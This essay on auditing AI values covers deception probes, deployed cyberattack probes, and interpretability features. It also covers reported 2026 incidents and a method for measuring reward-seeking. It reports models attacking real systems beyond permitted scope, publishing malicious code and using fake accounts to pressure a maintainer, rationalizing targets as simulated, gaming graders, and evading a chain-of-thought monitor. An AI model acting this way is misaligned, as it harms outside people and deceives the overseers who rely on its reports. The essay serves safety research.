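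The probe's AUC-ROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold where it flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. It transferred much better than the harm detectors in the last section, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still consider its performance insufficient for a robust defence.

If deception is rare, most of the probe's alarms are false. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses include 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches about 95 of them but also flags about 10,000 honest responses. It may also miss other kinds of lies. Ying and colleagues found that their truth probes mostly failed on sycophantic lying, so a probe that detects deception about insider trading may not detect flattery.

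### Probes for a deployed model

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports an unusually demanding test of how well probes work when conversations change form. Kramár, Engels and colleagues fitted probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wanted to stop misuse by users, not to audit the model's own values, but the method is the same.

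The training data contained short requests and conversations with several turns, but no long prompts. The long prompts in the test ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens, mostly harmless code. The table compares two linear probes, the probe that the researchers selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when they asked it to classify the requests:

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on harmless multi-turn security conversations |
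|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The first two probes differ only in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. The first averages over the whole prompt, and the second takes the highest value of a moving average. The second probe had almost no misses on long prompts, so the activations must have carried the signal, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations. The selected probe takes the highest score of any ten-token window, weighting the tokens within it, and avoids both the first probe's high miss rate on long prompts and the second's high false-positive rate.

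Multi-turn attacks remained difficult to detect even though the training data included some, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not fully solve the problem. Training on long prompts fixed the long-prompt problem for one type of probe, but it took 22 times as much compute.

A summary score would have hidden the worst failure. The researchers combined all the errors into one number, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack. The averaging probe's combined error was only 6.18 per cent, although it missed nearly every long attack. This weighting makes sense for a product that handles mostly innocent requests, but an auditor who wants to know whether a feature works in general needs the separate figures.

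Google nevertheless found the probes useful enough to deploy some in Gemini. They need little extra computation because the model already produces the activations. A combined system that passed the uncertain requests, about 8 per cent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Reading a model's doubts from its activations

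Developers also cite internal features in their reports on new models. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers gave its features names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same summary, reports that features for concealment and manipulation were active while the model did things such as searching the computer's memory for credentials.

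This is a reason to look closely at those episodes. But a feature's name is a researcher's interpretation, and a feature labeled "concealment" might also be active when a model reads about concealment or defends against it. To judge the evidence, it would help to know how active the same features are when the model does similar work within its permissions.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

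Anthropic first concluded that the model had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have relied on the model's statements for such a strong claim. Anthropic used two tools to look for differences between what the model wrote and what its activations encoded. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph that explains them. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word.

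- Words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", stood out in the T-lens at 11.6 per cent of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control.
- The model's reasoning called the environment simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoder's explanation indicated that it was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did.
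- Of 2,430 answers in which the model said that its actions were harmless, 103 (4 per cent) repeatedly produced explanations that mentioned rationalization.

Anthropic calls these results weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own, which seems right. The autoencoder can produce unfounded explanations. An explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that it could continue. The 19 per cent is also hard to interpret without the corresponding rate for an exercise that really is simulated.

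Anthropic did run a comparison for a second model, an internal research model involved in another incident. It found signs of rationalization in 10 of the 210 answers in which that model chose to continue, and none in answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But the model accepted this and stopped in only 15 of the 225 answers to the main question. If those 15 were the whole comparison group, they would show no signs about half the time even if the underlying rates were equal.

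Behavioural experiments gave clearer results, showing that Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the systems were real but rarely did so during the task. When researchers showed it the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the record, it judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly labelled outputs as real at only 1 per cent of its actions.

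Next, the researchers went back to the point just before the model committed to publishing the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it then acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent.

### A model that called an attack harmful and carried it out

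A separate incident, also in July 2026, occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. Internet access was on and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

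*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the moment before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With each version of the summary, they let the model continue in a simulated environment and, separately, asked it about the attack.

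After about four edits, the model said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. The attack rate fell, to 3 runs in 25, only when the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

Five of the six other models in the comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5 and two other Claude models.

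The model recognizes harm when asked about it directly, so an auditor who fitted a harmfulness probe on those answers might find an excellent feature and conclude that the model recognizes harm generally. But when models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may never have made the judgement that the probe was fitted to detect.

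Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers observed supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary mistakes should sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. They say their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they had little information about the model's training.

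In Anthropic's own incident, by contrast, a single line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route in every run, though in 22 per cent of runs it then looked for a simulated alternative. The two results may differ partly because Anthropic inserted its line into the latest output, while Järviniemi and colleagues placed their evidence in a summary of past work. Position made a large difference in another Anthropic experiment, where a reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing in the record, but 40 per cent of the time after three more turns. A test that checks whether the model obeys an instruction immediately after giving it would therefore overestimate how well the model obeys during long tasks.

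### What a judgement of low risk can rest on

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, blog post, 2026). Such an assessment need not depend on the models' values, because limited capabilities or outside safeguards can also keep the risk low.

METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using as part of its evidence its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic found that the cyberattack filters it runs with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main attacks.

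A judgement that a model is low-risk because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its values, may be correct. But it is almost no evidence that the model applies a value generally, and it has to be made again for each more capable model. Judging the values themselves is harder. Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

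### Following a value or pleasing a grader

Even a long record of good behaviour is ambiguous if the model has learned what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards. A model that follows its developers' intentions and a model that tries to satisfy the grader give the same answers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, auditors need cases where the grader rewards something else, just as they need cases where the truth and the expected answer differ to tell those two apart.

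Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, create such cases by changing what the model believes about its grader. They work as follows:

1. They make two copies of a model.
2. They fine-tune one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other copy, the documents state the reverse.
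3. They give both copies a task in which the model has promised its supervisor something and can finish only by breaking the promise.
4. They subtract the rate of broken promises in the second copy from the rate in the first.

If the model favors the grader, it breaks more promises in the first copy, so the difference is positive. If it favors the leadership, the difference is negative. If it ignores both or weighs them equally, the difference is about zero.

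The researchers applied this to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion and 24 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a difference of 16 percentage points. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, a difference of 78 points.

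In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents had the side effect of reducing promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the copies is important because someone who tested only the first copy against the original model would have concluded that the documents made it more honest.

The same method distinguished a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests from the unmodified model. The trained version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Reading the chain of thought would have been a less complete test. In a separate set of evaluations, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

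These results concern intermediate checkpoints, not the o3 that OpenAI released, and fine-tuning on false documents may change more than one belief. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so a model might show it on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Still, the method can help show whether a model is honest mainly when it expects the grader to reward honesty. A probe for honesty cannot show this, because both copies of the late checkpoint might represent honesty equally well even if their behavior depends on that expectation.

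### Five ways to misread an internal feature

Auditors can go wrong by trusting a feature too much or by expecting one that the model doesn't need. The table gives an example of each mistake and a test that could expose it:

| Mistake | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a correlate for the value | Harm detectors flagged harmless requests phrased like harmful ones | Vary the value and the correlate separately |
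| Trusting a feature that the model does not use | The invariant match feature in the matching-token network has no effect on new vocabularies | Change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes, on several kinds of input |
| Testing too narrowly | A Gemini probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones | Change the length, format and task |
| Overlooking a stronger aim | A late o3 checkpoint broke promises when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion | Set the value against other aims of increasing strength |
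| Raising a false alarm over a missing feature | An averaging probe lost a signal that the activations still carried | Try other probes, and test the behaviour directly |

A feature that a model doesn't use can look the same as one that it uses but overrides. In the last section's calculation, a model tells the truth when ah − bk is positive, where h marks a lie, k marks a reason to tell it, and a and b are their weights. If a = 0, the model does not use h. If a = 1 and bk = 2, the model uses h, but the reason to lie outweighs it. In both cases, the model lies, and a probe reads h perfectly.

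To tell them apart, a researcher can weaken the competing aim. If h has any weight, it should begin to affect the choice once that aim is weak enough. Anthropic tried something close to this with its internal research model, which had lost access to its assigned target. When new instructions allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it did so in every run within four turns of losing the target. In the original run, without that option, the model had gone on to attack other systems.

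This suggests that pressure to finish was part of the cause. It doesn't show how much avoiding harm influenced the model's choice, because the model might have taken the exit even if all the remaining targets were simulated. Testing this would require offering the same exit when some remaining targets are real and when all are simulated, then comparing the results.

The evidence on Mythos 5 is also mixed. Adding facts about the target changed what the model said but not how often it attacked, as one would expect if the judgement had no influence. However, an unambiguous statement did stop the model in Anthropic's experiment, which suggests that the judgement has some influence but is usually outweighed. Each explanation could be true at different points in a long task.

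Concluding from a missing feature that a model doesn't follow a rule is the only one of these mistakes that makes the model look worse than it is. The feature may be in another layer or in a nonlinear form, or the model may follow the rule by a different method, as some of the group-operation networks without a guarantee did. An auditor who required one particular honesty direction could reject a model that behaves honestly for other reasons. When the feature represents something bad, such as a hidden goal, it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and judge the model safer than it is because the feature wasn't found. A search that finds no hidden goal is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found one if it existed.

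### What internal evidence contributes

Despite these problems, auditors are better off with access to activations than without it. Many of the objections concern using a feature to settle whether a model is safe, but features are useful mainly for other purposes.

A feature can help auditors choose which responses to read even when most of the responses it flags are false positives. In the earlier example, about 95 of roughly 10,100 flagged responses were deceptive. That is less than 1 per cent, but about 94 times the rate among all responses. An auditor who read a thousand flagged responses would find about nine deceptive ones, but would probably find none in a thousand chosen at random. The auditor can judge each response on its content, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the probe.

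Internal evidence can also contradict a claim, which requires much less evidence than establishing one. The claim that a model attacks only because it believes its targets are simulated applies to every attack, so clear evidence that it represented one target as real and attacked anyway would refute it. The signals in Mythos 5 were too weak to do this alone, but they gave researchers a reason to doubt the model's account that was independent of what the model said. By contrast, one of Anthropic's monitors, which read the chain of thought, would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

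Internal features may be most useful for deciding which behavioural tests to run. If an internal signal suggests that a model has noticed a real target at action 81, researchers can return to that action, change the evidence and see how the model behaves. The result is useful whether or not the signal was right.

Internal evidence may also become more important as behavioural tests become less informative. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the later Claude models considered this much more often, so the researchers can't say how much of the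 improvement reflects better values and how much better recognition of tests. A reliable internal measure of whether a model takes a situation to be a test would help separate the two, although it would need the same checks as any other feature.

### How much a clean record guarantees

Suppose that a model passes every behavioural test. If it fails in a share p of situations, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

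(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 3,000, the bound is about 0.1 per cent, so a model that passes all 3,000 tests could still fail up to 10,000 times in ten million uses. Lowering that to ten failures would take about three million tests without a failure. Popular models handle far more than ten million requests, so random testing is a slow way to gain confidence about rare but serious failures.

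The bound also requires the tests to be independent. If the 3,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 30 runs each, and a model always behaves the same way within a scenario, there are only 100 independent tests. The bound then rises to about 3 per cent, or 300,000 failures in ten million uses. Real models vary from run to run, so the right figure lies between the two.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report no confirmed case of research sabotage in four models. This suggests that sabotage is rare in situations like those they tested, but not that it never happens. The result applies to real research only as far as real research resembles the tests.

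How closely the tests resemble actual use matters more than the number of tests. Suppose the model fails in 0.1 per cent of uses that resemble the tests, which make up 99.5 per cent of the total, and in all of the other 0.5 per cent. The overall failure rate is then about 0.6 per cent, or 60,000 failures in ten million uses. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would tighten the bound on the failure rate for familiar uses, but the 50,000 failures in unfamiliar uses would remain.

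A proof about the weights, like the compact proofs for small group-operation networks, could cover inputs outside the tests, but nobody has such a proof for a value in a large language model. Untested situations need not be unusual. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Clean results on its other exercises, however many, would not have shown how a model would behave in that case.
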